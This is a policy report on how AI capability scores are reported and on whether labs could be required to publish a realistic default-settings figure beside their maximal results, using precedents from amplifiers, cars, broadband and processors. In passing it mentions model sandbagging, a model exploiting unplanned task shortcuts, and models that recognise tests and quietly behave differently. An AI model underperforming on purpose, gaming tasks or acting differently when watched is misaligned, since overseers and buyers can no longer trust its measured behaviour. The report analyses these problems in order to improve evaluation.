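The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it should test general-purpose AI models for systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks. For these tests, Appendix 3 asks for elicitation that is at least state of the art. The elicitation should also minimise the danger of under-elicitation, where the tester fails to draw out what the model can do, and of deception by the model, including sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability.

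Signatories must at least match two things:

1. the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study;
2. the expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools, based on the products planned for the model and on known uses of similar models.

The code joins the two with "and", so it requires both a misuse setting and an expected use setting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight AI companies' practices with the appendix, gives the same interpretation.

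The second requirement, like the first, is meant to help avoid under-elicitation and deception, as the code introduces both with the words "For this" after stating that aim. Testers have to reproduce the expected scaffold mainly because a model may be more capable inside a finished product than in a bare test. A company could meet the requirement without measuring how often its model succeeds at ordinary work, because the subject throughout is systemic risk.

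The rest of the appendix also favors measuring the maximum. Testing teams should have the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, a computing budget large enough for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find software faults or refusals that might artificially lower the result. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Companies should also test separately how well their safety measures work, including when someone is trying to defeat them. Together, these tests would show what a model can do without protection and how much the protection helps.

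### A maximal result with its conditions attached

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from the hardest simulated network the institute has built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the designers deliberately left no way in and tested whether a model could find one by itself.

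GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are too many to be luck, and imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was at least 78% under the conditions of the test. The result is a maximum because of those conditions, three of which made the task easier than attacking a well-run company with the public version of the model.

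| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Raised it |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team watched or responded | Raised it |
| A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended | Raised it |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably lowered it |
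| No person helped, and AISI could have used a bigger budget or a better scaffold | Lowered it |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The advice is right about the models' ability in that environment, where more money or human help could only have improved the result. It would be wrong about their chances against a real company, because an alert security team might have stopped every run, and Zero Energy can't show whether one would have.

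AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, compared with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run made the headline, as in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), although the article also gives the medians. Some coverage set the five hours against the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that the comparison is between the time taken to build a test and the time taken to pass it, and shows nothing about how long human attackers would need.

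### Room for a second figure

The safety case rules out replacing the maximum with a workload figure. A laboratory that reported only its model's performance on ordinary office work would leave out everything Zero Energy showed, and few office tasks would have given any sign of it.

It also rules out a fixed discount. Multiplying GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% by 0.7 would produce a number that doesn't correspond to anything AISI observed. If a safety rule used a threshold score, the discount could move a model below the threshold without making the model any safer. A discount also assumes that the published figure is too high, but for a dangerous ability it may well be too low.

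Both arguments are compatible with publishing a second figure beside the maximum, as long as the two figures measure related things. A network defender would learn nothing from a bookkeeping score published beside the Zero Energy result. A more useful second figure would come from running the same test with OpenAI's safeguards on, or with a security team responding. AISI already plans something similar for the next version, which will test models that start outside the network separately from models that start with a foothold inside it.

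Some testers now publish both average and maximum figures, though not always for the same tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on long simulated attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. Because the two figures come from different tests, readers can't tell how far the average falls below the maximum on either.

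Reporting a second figure carries a risk. If the public version of a model refused every request in a test like Zero Energy, a company could advertise a success rate of zero, and readers might forget that safeguards can fail or that someone might steal the model. The figure for the unprotected model therefore has to stay equally prominent. Cost is a smaller worry in this case. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price come to about $2,000, so repeating them with safeguards on would be cheap, but it would be expensive to pay a security team to defend the network through every run.

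Forecasters would gain from the second figure too. Kapoor and colleagues say only that what is possible today "might soon be widespread", which does not always happen. If a laboratory published both figures for each new model, forecasters could see how long its best results took to become ordinary. AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives one such interval, four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks and for the spread from one group of models to the other.

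## Rules in other industries that put a realistic figure beside a headline

Premise 4 is that requiring laboratories to publish a workload figure would help readers enough to justify the burden. There is little evidence on this from AI so far, but sellers of amplifiers, cars, broadband and processors have worked under similar rules for years. New cars in the United States must carry a fuel economy label, while the other three rules apply only to sellers who choose to advertise a power, speed or score.

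### Amplifier power

In the early 1970s, American shoppers could not compare stereo amplifiers by their advertised watts because each manufacturer tested in its own way. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) states that a buyer who wanted a realistic figure had to take the advertised "music power", deduct 10 to 25% and halve the result. An advertised 100 watts therefore meant about 38 to 45 watts in normal use. The industry had failed to agree on a standard since the mid-1950s, so the commission imposed one in 1974.

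The 1974 rule fixed some of the test conditions. The room had to be at least 25°C, for example, so that nobody could cool an amplifier while driving it harder than it could stand at home. But sellers could still largely choose three other conditions, as long as they disclosed them:

- **Load impedance**, which is how much the loudspeaker resists the current. One amplifier might deliver 550 watts into 2 ohms but only 215 into 8.
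- **Frequency range.** A poor amplifier may reach full power on a trumpet note but not on a bass drum.
- **Distortion.** The same amplifier might produce 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5%.

Disclosing the test conditions did not work. In a review that began in 2020, the commission's staff found dozens of products advertised with significantly different power ratings and traced the differences to the test conditions. The commission concluded that ordinary buyers were unlikely to understand the conditions or use them to correct the figures. AI companies now disclose many of their test conditions in footnotes, and the history of amplifiers suggests that this helps specialists much more than casual readers.

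Since August 2024, amplifier manufacturers have had to rate power at 8 ohms, from 20 to 20,000 hertz (roughly the range of human hearing), with no more than 1% distortion and noise. The amplifier must first run at full power for five minutes. The result appears as the "FTC Power Output Rating". A seller may add a higher figure, but it must be less prominent and carry a warning that it was not tested under the official standard. Neither the official rating nor that warning may go in a footnote.

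The commission had to use some judgement in choosing the test conditions. It first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, but dropped it after a commenter pointed out that no valve amplifier reviewed by the magazine *Stereophile* in ten years could have met it. It also asked how people use multichannel home cinema amplifiers. It received no evidence, so it kept its older guidance, which requires at least the two front channels to run at full power together. The official load therefore rests partly on an assumption about ordinary use, even though an amplifier has only one job.

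Manufacturers do the testing and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. The commission expected little extra cost, since manufacturers already measure power. The industry disagreed, and the Consumer Technology Association asked for the new conditions to apply only to products designed, tested and made after the rule took effect (Federal Trade Commission, *Petition for Rulemaking of Consumer Technology Association*, 2024). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued that uniform tests burden small and specialist makers most (CEI, 2025). That worry is reasonable, but a maker who finds the test too expensive can sell amplifiers without quoting watts.

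### Fuel economy labels

American fuel economy labels have used both a fixed discount and a fuller measurement. The original figures came from two laboratory tests, one for city driving and one for highway driving, and the highway test never went above 60 miles an hour. Drivers usually got fewer miles per gallon than the cars had achieved in the tests, so from the 1985 model year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) multiplied every city result by 0.90 and every highway result by 0.78.

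Those multipliers became less accurate as road speeds rose and air conditioning became more common. EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) replaced them starting with the 2008 model year. The new method adds three tests to the original two, covering fast and aggressive driving, air conditioning and cold weather. EPA expected city figures to fall by about 12% on average and by as much as 30% for some vehicles.

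Manufacturers don't always have to run all five tests. The regulations, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, also allow a "derived" method that adjusts the two older tests by formula. For city driving in 2008, the formula was

gallons per mile on the label = 0.003259 + 1.1805 × gallons per mile in the laboratory

The fixed term adds the same amount to every car's fuel use per mile, so it lowers the ratings of efficient cars by the largest percentage. The rating of a car that got 25 miles per gallon in the laboratory city test fell from 22.5 under the old multiplier to 19.8, a drop of 12%. For a car that got 67, about what Toyota's Prius achieved, the rating fell from 60 to 48, a drop of 20%. EPA explained that hybrids are more sensitive than other cars to cold weather and air conditioning, and predicted that their city figures would fall by 20 to 30%.

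This makes a discount somewhat more defensible, since a formula can give a fair estimate of ordinary performance without testing every product for it. But the EPA could fit this formula only because it had results from many cars on all five tests, and next year's cars work much like this year's. AI models change faster, and the correction built into the Center for AI Safety's automated judge failed on the next generation.

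Manufacturers test their own cars, and the EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. In 2012 those tests showed that the fuel-economy figures on about 900,000 Hyundai and Kia cars were overstated. The companies corrected the labels, compensated owners and later paid a $100 million civil penalty.

The rule's contents list (EPA (2006)) states that the label changes do not affect the fuel economy standards that each manufacturer's fleet must meet, or the test procedures for them. The same car therefore has one official figure for buyers and a higher one for regulators. This can confuse people who see both, but it let the EPA make the label more realistic without tightening a legal limit.

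### Broadband speeds

Until 2018, a British broadband company could advertise "up to" a given speed if at least 10% of its customers could get it. Research by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, found that most people expected to get the headline speed or something close to it. CAP and BCAP, the committees that write the advertising codes, brought in new guidance on 23 May 2018. Under it, at least half of customers should be able to get the advertised speed between 8 and 10 pm, when the network is busiest, and the advertisement should describe that speed as "average".

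The committees had also considered a range, from the 20th-percentile customer's speed to the 80th-percentile customer's. They rejected it because people tended to overestimate where in the range they would fall, and because two overlapping ranges are hard to compare on a billboard. A curve of AI scores against cost has the same drawback in an advertisement, though it can be useful in a technical report.

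The consumer group Which? found that headline speeds quickly fell by 41% on the cheapest deals and by an average of 15% across the 12 biggest providers' deals. ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018) stresses that the connections themselves had not slowed. Advertised speeds for standard copper services went from "up to" 17 megabits a second to an average of about 10. Those for services that used fibre for part of the route went from 76 to between 63 and 67, and Virgin Media's advertised cable speeds rose.

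If the committees had told every company to cut its headline speed by 15%, copper services would still have looked much too fast and Virgin Media's would have looked too slow.

The guidance is only a recommendation, and a company may use another method if it can persuade the ASA that the advertisement won't mislead. Under CAP's current advice, providers can collect the data themselves or use an independent body. In 2022 the ASA accepted Virgin Media's method of measuring the average speed of its Gig1 service but found that the company had given too little information for others to verify it.

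ISPreview noticed several weaknesses within three months of the change. Quite a few smaller companies still advertised "up to" speeds. Some providers quoted the same averages as their competitors. Different networks and customers should produce different numbers, so these providers may not all have been using their own data. The new guidance concentrated on downloads, and sellers can respond to a rule about one figure by saying less about another. Most of the biggest companies had also stopped mentioning upload speeds on their main product pages.

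### Base and peak in processor tests

The closest precedent for AI comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include hardware makers, software companies and universities. Its CPU tests measure how quickly a computer runs programs taken mostly from real applications, such as a chess engine, a compiler and an ocean model. SPEC (2026) released the latest version in May, with 52 benchmarks in four suites.

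A program's speed depends on the compiler and its options, so SPEC defines two results. For a "base" result, the tester uses the same optimisation options for every program in a suite, while for a "peak" result the tester may tune them for each program. Under the SPEC run rules, base is meant to reflect the performance available to a user who cares about speed but doesn't want to spend time tuning individual programs.

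SPEC's fair-use rules require any public claim to include the base result and make the peak result optional, except that a company may publish an estimated peak without a base estimate. AI laboratories tend to do the reverse, leading with the tuned score, and may publish nothing else. Both SPEC results are measurements, so they are more like two scores for the same AI model than like a supercomputer's theoretical peak and its measured speed.

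Several of SPEC's other rules deal with problems that the earlier sections found in AI scores:

| Problem | SPEC's rule |
|---|---|
| Quoting the best of several runs | Run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run |
| Testing a product that nobody can buy | All parts must be generally available within three months of publication |
| Selling a weaker product than the one tested | Republish if the finished system is more than 1.75% slower overall than the pre-release one |
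| Leaving out the test conditions | Disclose enough for someone else to reproduce the result |

The version of o3 that OpenAI previewed never went on sale, so it would have broken the availability rule. If a software update slows a computer down after it has shipped, SPEC encourages the tester to republish the results but doesn't require it. The lack of a requirement would matter more for AI services, which can change every few weeks.

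SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. Companies can submit results for review by their peers, many of them competitors with good reason to look for mistakes. Checking a result also takes little time. On one 2019 server, the four suites took about 30 hours in total to run at both levels of tuning, according to SPEC's overview.

A base result uses ordinary tuning, but SPEC chooses the programs, so it is not a workload figure as this report uses the term. SPEC itself says that no standard benchmark can replace a test of the buyer's own application. An AI laboratory could follow the base-result model by running all its usual benchmarks with one scaffold and one effort setting. That would remove much of the special tuning from the figures, but the benchmarks would still differ from the work people do in their jobs.

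### Regulators that prefer a calculated peak

Some rules deliberately use the theoretical peak. From 2006, the United States decided which computers needed an export licence partly by their Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). For each processor, an exporter multiplies the peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic by a weight, then adds up the results:

APP = sum of (weight × peak rate)

Adjusted Peak Performance uses a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines had shown the highest efficiency on the widest range of programs, and that the 0.9 was based on the share of peak performance they achieved on the applications of interest.

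The weights could reverse a ranking. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 ordinary processors had a peak of 21.3 teraFLOPS and an APP of 6.4. A Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors had a lower peak, 18.5 teraFLOPS, but a higher APP, 16.6. The government applied a fixed discount to each class of machine and accepted the inaccuracy. According to the guide, software tuning alone can double an application's speed, and no simple formula can allow for this.

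The bureau wanted a rating that was a single number, easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. A calculated peak meets all four requirements. An exporter can usually find the inputs in a brochure, and an official can check the multiplication without switching the machine on. A benchmark result would depend on which program the exporter ran and how hard it tried, and an exporter who wants to avoid a licence has an incentive to run the test badly. The buyer may also run a different program.

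The European Commission faces a similar problem with AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the total from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 4,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOPS. The total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.03 × 10²⁵ at 50%, which is above it. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so an honest developer could report a figure on either side of the threshold.

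A low utilisation figure keeps the model out of the stricter category here, whereas engineers who boast about efficiency have an incentive to report a high one. Developers may instead estimate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, which gives officials a figure to compare with the hardware estimate. The main attraction of both methods is that a developer can do the calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

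Calculated thresholds still go out of date. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) expected a single processor to reach an APP of 2 within a year, more than the guide had given a Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors. Companies also design products to fit the formula. Export Compliance Daily reports that the bureau added a "performance density" threshold to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the previous year's rules. Lowering the old threshold instead would have caught too much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it would also have covered gaming chips.

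### Goodhart's law and European cars

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical relationships broke down when officials tried to use them to guide decisions.

European car emissions are one of the best-documented examples. Manufacturers measured carbon dioxide in a standard laboratory test, and governments used the results for consumer labels, car taxes in many countries and, later, binding targets. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Real emissions from new cars were about 8% above the official figures in 2001 and about 39% above them in 2017.

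With gaps of that size, a 30% fall in official emissions would mean a real fall of only about 10%. The test had hardly changed, but manufacturers had learned to exploit its tolerances, for instance by starting with a fully charged battery, and had fitted technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. This is a further problem for any fixed discount, because a buyer who had learned in 2001 to add 8% to the official figure would have been badly wrong by 2017.

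The EU began replacing the test in 2017 with a longer and faster one. It also required new cars to carry meters that record the fuel they use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their new official figures, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times theirs. The official figure for a plug-in hybrid is a weighted average of its emissions on the battery and on the engine. The hybrids' gap came more from those weights than from laboratory error, because the weights assumed far more battery driving than owners did.

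SPEC's rules ban "benchmark specials", tuning methods that help a SPEC program but not independent real ones. In early 2024, SPEC ruled that versions of Intel's compiler had sped up one benchmark with a method based on advance knowledge of its code and data. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results, and cites an estimate that the method could raise a suite's overall score by 9%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares one affected system with a newer and faster one whose compiler lacked the method. The newer system scored higher on nine of the ten programs and clearly lower on the tenth.

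Most of the affected results dated from 2022 and 2023, so buyers had relied on some of them for a year or more. Still, a 9% distortion is small compared with the gaps in AI scores, and SPEC's remedy is worth copying. A company can get a disputed method accepted by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. For AI, the equivalent would be to check whether a prompt, scaffold or round of training that raises a benchmark score also helps on similar tasks from other sources.

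AI is more exposed to this problem than cars are, because a developer can train a model on the test questions, sometimes without meaning to. A model can also find shortcuts nobody planned, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks.

### What AI shares with these cases

The rules that worked best had most of these four features: an agreed unit, a load that stayed the same for years, cheap independent checks, and one main use for the product.

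| Product | Agreed unit | Stable load | Cheap independent check | One main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | Watts | Yes | Yes, with laboratory instruments | Yes |
| US cars | Miles per gallon | Yes, with a major revision for 2008 | Fairly, by retesting a sample | Yes |
| UK broadband | Megabits per second | Yes, the same two hours every evening | Partly, since home Wi-Fi distorts users' own tests | Mostly |
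| Processors (SPEC) | Speed relative to a reference machine | For about nine years at a time | Yes | No |
| General-purpose AI | None across different kinds of task | Rarely | Only where a program can mark the answers | No |

The requirement AI testing is least able to meet is a stable workload. SPEC retired the 2017 version of its CPU tests on 17 November 2026, after nine years of use, which is much longer than AI benchmarks tend to last. For three months before it stopped accepting results on the old version, SPEC required results on both. It offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones. An AI test that needed replacing every year would be in such a changeover for much of the time it was in use.

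The lack of one main use is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because processors lack one too. SPEC publishes a separate score for each of its four suites, along with the result for every program in them. It can do this because each program's output is either right or wrong, and its running time can be measured. Only some AI work can be scored that way, and the rest needs human reviewers, who cost far more than a day or two of server time.

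The evidence for Premise 4 is therefore better for some AI figures than for others. A rule like SPEC's, which would require the same benchmarks to be run under one ordinary configuration, doesn't depend on agreement about what people use AI for, and the laboratories already have the tests. A single official figure for ordinary work would be more like a plug-in hybrid's rating, which depends on an assumption about the customer.

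The benefits to buyers are also less certain than the change in the headlines. Broadband advertisements became more accurate within weeks, but Which?'s figures don't show whether anyone chose a better service as a result. The costs were modest in all four industries, mainly because sellers were already measuring their products and the rules only specified how to do it. AI laboratories already measure their models on benchmarks, but not yet on ordinary work.

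## Whether AI labs should have to publish a workload figure

California and New York have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, but both laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, and neither requires a laboratory to report how well its model does ordinary work. Advertising law forbids misleading claims but doesn't prescribe what a company must measure. A duty to publish a workload figure would therefore be new, and whether its benefits to readers would outweigh its burdens (Premise 4) depends heavily on how lawmakers design it.

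### What the frontier AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

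The list of intended uses would be a natural place for a workload figure. Under current law, a developer can list bookkeeping as an intended use without reporting how often the model does it correctly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the act's transparency reports as identical to California's. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and California legislatures both wrote that they wanted "standardized, and objective" disclosure, but the sections on transparency reports specify no test or format. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026)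 adds that California's law, SB 53, does not require an independent audit, although an earlier bill that the governor vetoed did.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further on both points. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July and have since revised it. In the July version, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own risk frameworks, and the Commerce Department could set the format of their reports. A common format would make reports easier to compare, but the frameworks and audits still concern catastrophic risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two other major proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law. All would set up evaluations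 and let the government block dangerous models, and an official making that decision needs to know the worst a model can do.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its main requirements, including comparable transparency reports, rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. This is a strong objection to requiring an official figure for ordinary work, but a weaker one to requiring a second score on a benchmark that a lab already runs.

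### The Workado case

Federal law bans deceptive advertising for any product, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already applied that ban to a benchmark score. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text. On other text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The students had posted these results online, and Workado had done no testing of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

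The 98.3% figure was a real measurement, but on the wrong workload. The FTC then made a smaller mistake of the same kind. In its April 2025 announcement, it gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the model detected. Its overall accuracy was 74.5%. If the test material was half human and half AI, the model also recognised about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin toss would have got about half of each kind right.

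The final order, which the FTC approved that August, lets Workado advertise how well its detector works only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Each violation could cost up to $53,088. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing. The order binds only Workado, though other companies can expect the FTC to apply the same reasoning to them.

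The case has fairly narrow implications for frontier labs. If OpenAI advertised Astra as "98% accurate at mathematics", it would be doing roughly what Workado did. "98% on FrontierMath Tier 4" is specific and true, and nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI would have to add a score for bookkeeping. The ban on deception applies when a company extends its score to other work, but probably not when it names the benchmark and readers extend the score themselves.

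SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban materially false or misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own framework, so neither ban would cover an inflated coding score.

### NIST's draft and the Princeton comment

The closest thing to an American standard for reporting AI scores is a voluntary NIST document, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not seem to have published a final version. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own guide in July, it still cited the draft.

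The draft follows an evaluation from choosing the benchmark to writing up the results. Its last practice, 3.3, is to report qualified claims, in other words claims that come with their limits. In their comment, the Princeton University researchers supported this and suggested three specific qualifications:

- Evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability.
- They should not assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable.
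- They should state whether the claim is about a system that a person supervises or one that works alone.

The researchers also want evaluation reports to give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and to show how much the outcome of each task varies between runs. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the variance is

variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance of an agent's results on a task is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. A low average variance therefore means that the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. NIST's draft lets evaluators trade off the number of runs per task against cost. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

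They also note that an aircraft system has to meet reliability targets before it enters service, and suggest that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about releasing AI. That would go well beyond disclosure, because a model could fail to meet the threshold. Checking a strict threshold might also require an impractical number of test runs.

### What current reports leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked which details came with them. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of cases, including the temperature in 93.9% and the limit on output length in 95.6%. For agents, their database never included the evaluation plan or the limits the agents worked under.

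The researchers also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

Those figures probably make the labs look more secretive than they are. The researchers gathered results automatically from leaderboards and other databases, as well as from volunteers, so a setting a company gives only in a footnote, as OpenAI did for Astra, may count as missing. But a buyer who sees the score on a leaderboard doesn't see the footnote either.

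Outside checks are rare too. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't allow for random variation between runs. Independent checks are rarest for the abilities that laboratories advertise most. Results that came only from the developer were much more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

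Filling every gap in the database would still not produce a workload figure. An engineer who knew the temperature and the output limit could repeat the lab's test, but those settings would not help a customer learn how the product behaves as sold.

### Five designs for a disclosure rule

A rule could require any of five things, which differ a lot in cost. The table is based on a hypothetical 200-task benchmark on which the lab has already measured its best score.

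| Design | What readers would learn | Extra runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions only | How the laboratory got its best score | None | Few readers can work out what the conditions mean for them |
| Default-settings score beside each maximum | How the product does in one attempt as sold | 200, or 1,000 with five repeats | Covers only the tasks in the benchmark |
| Score-against-cost curve | How much extra spending improves the result | 1,000 for five spending levels | Hard to read in an advertisement |
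| Reliability profile | How steady the product is when tasks repeat or wording changes | 2,000 for five repeats and five rewordings | Several numbers to weigh, with no agreed weights |
| Independent test on unseen tasks | Whether the score holds up on fresh tasks | 200, plus the work of writing the tasks | Slow, and somebody has to pay the testers |

Disclosing the conditions is the least burdensome design, and the other four depend on it. The FTC tried requiring only disclosure for amplifiers for fifty years before giving up on that approach.

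The second design, a default-settings score, is close to SPEC's base result for processors. The default and peak scores come from the same tasks, so any gap between them comes from the configuration and a little chance. A laboratory might respond by raising the default reasoning effort to improve its score. Customers would then get the higher effort but also pay more for it, so the rule should require laboratories to publish the cost per task beside each score. If the app and the developer interface behave differently, each needs its own score. Like SPEC's base result, this score is not a true workload figure unless the benchmark resembles real work.

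A curve of score against cost contains the most information and would suit a technical report. Marking the default setting on the curve would show readers which part describes ordinary use. The score at that mark is the same number that would appear in the advertisement under the second design.

The reliability profile matters most for agents that work without supervision, such as one that issues refunds overnight.

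Independent testing is the only one of the five that doesn't rely on the laboratory's honesty, and NIST has started to build some of what is needed for it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes another NIST project, which studies how AI systems behave when people use them in realistic settings. Neither is set up to test every new model at release. Spot-checking the laboratories' own default-settings scores would be more practical, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency retests a sample of cars.

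### A sample disclosure

The table below shows how a disclosure might look for an imaginary model on an imaginary benchmark of 200 office tasks that a program can mark. **Every number in it is invented.**

| | Maximal result | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91% | 68% |
| Margin of error (95% confidence) | ±4 points | ±5 points |
| Attempts | Best of four, chosen by automatic tests | One, averaged over five runs |
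| Reasoning effort | Highest available | As a new customer finds it |
| Scaffold | Custom, not for sale | As sold |
| Cost per task, all attempts included | $14.00 | $1.10 |
| Tasks solved on all five runs | Not measured | 49% |
| Tasks solved on at least one of five runs | Not measured | 84% |
| Average variance per task | Not measured | 0.07 |
| Score with reworded requests | Not measured | 61% |

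An advertisement would need only the two scores, the two costs and the words "best of four" and "default settings". The rest, including the model version and test date, could go on a linked page.

A buyer who can't check the answers should expect about 68 correct results from 100 tasks like these, at $1.62 each. A buyer with good automatic tests might pay $15.38 per solved task to reach the 91%, but would first have to build something like the custom scaffold. The model solves 49% of the tasks every time and never solves 16%. On the remaining 35%, nobody can tell in advance whether a given run will succeed.

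The linked page should also split the default score by type of task. Suppose the score is 85% on the 100 routine tasks, 60% on 60 intermediate ones and 37.5% on 40 difficult ones, which averages to the same 68%. A buyer whose work is 70% routine, 20% intermediate and 10% difficult can then estimate a score for that work of 59.5 + 12 + 3.75, or about 75%.

Filling in the right-hand column would cost $2,200, compared with $2,800 for the maximal result. Half of that $2,200 would cover five ordinary runs of every task, and the other half would cover five reworded runs.

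### Cost, gaming and short-lived results

Actual prices lead to a similar conclusion when a program grades the answers. Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $3.26 a task for Astra on its index, so five runs of 200 tasks would cost $3,260. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the more expensive tests, at roughly $30,000 for each of ARC Prize's Astra results. Five runs would cost about $150,000, or 0.03% of the annual revenue threshold for the stricter duties in the state laws.

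The cost objection is strongest for tests that people have to mark. The Remote Labor Index needs three reviewers for every project, so a rule that required five repeats would mean fifteen reviews per project. A company might reasonably stop running such tests, which are some of the most realistic available. A rule should therefore start with tests that a program can mark. Cost is also a bigger problem for outside testers than for laboratories. The international network's guide acknowledges that outside testers may not be able to afford all of its recommendations, but does not say which ones they should drop.

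The risk of gaming is harder to address. NIST's draft framework for building customised tests, AI 200-2, applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and a mandatory default-settings score would give laboratories a new target to tune for. The international network says models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it. This is a serious flaw in a figure meant to show how the product behaves when nobody is testing it, and spot checks with fresh, realistic tasks would reduce but not eliminate it.

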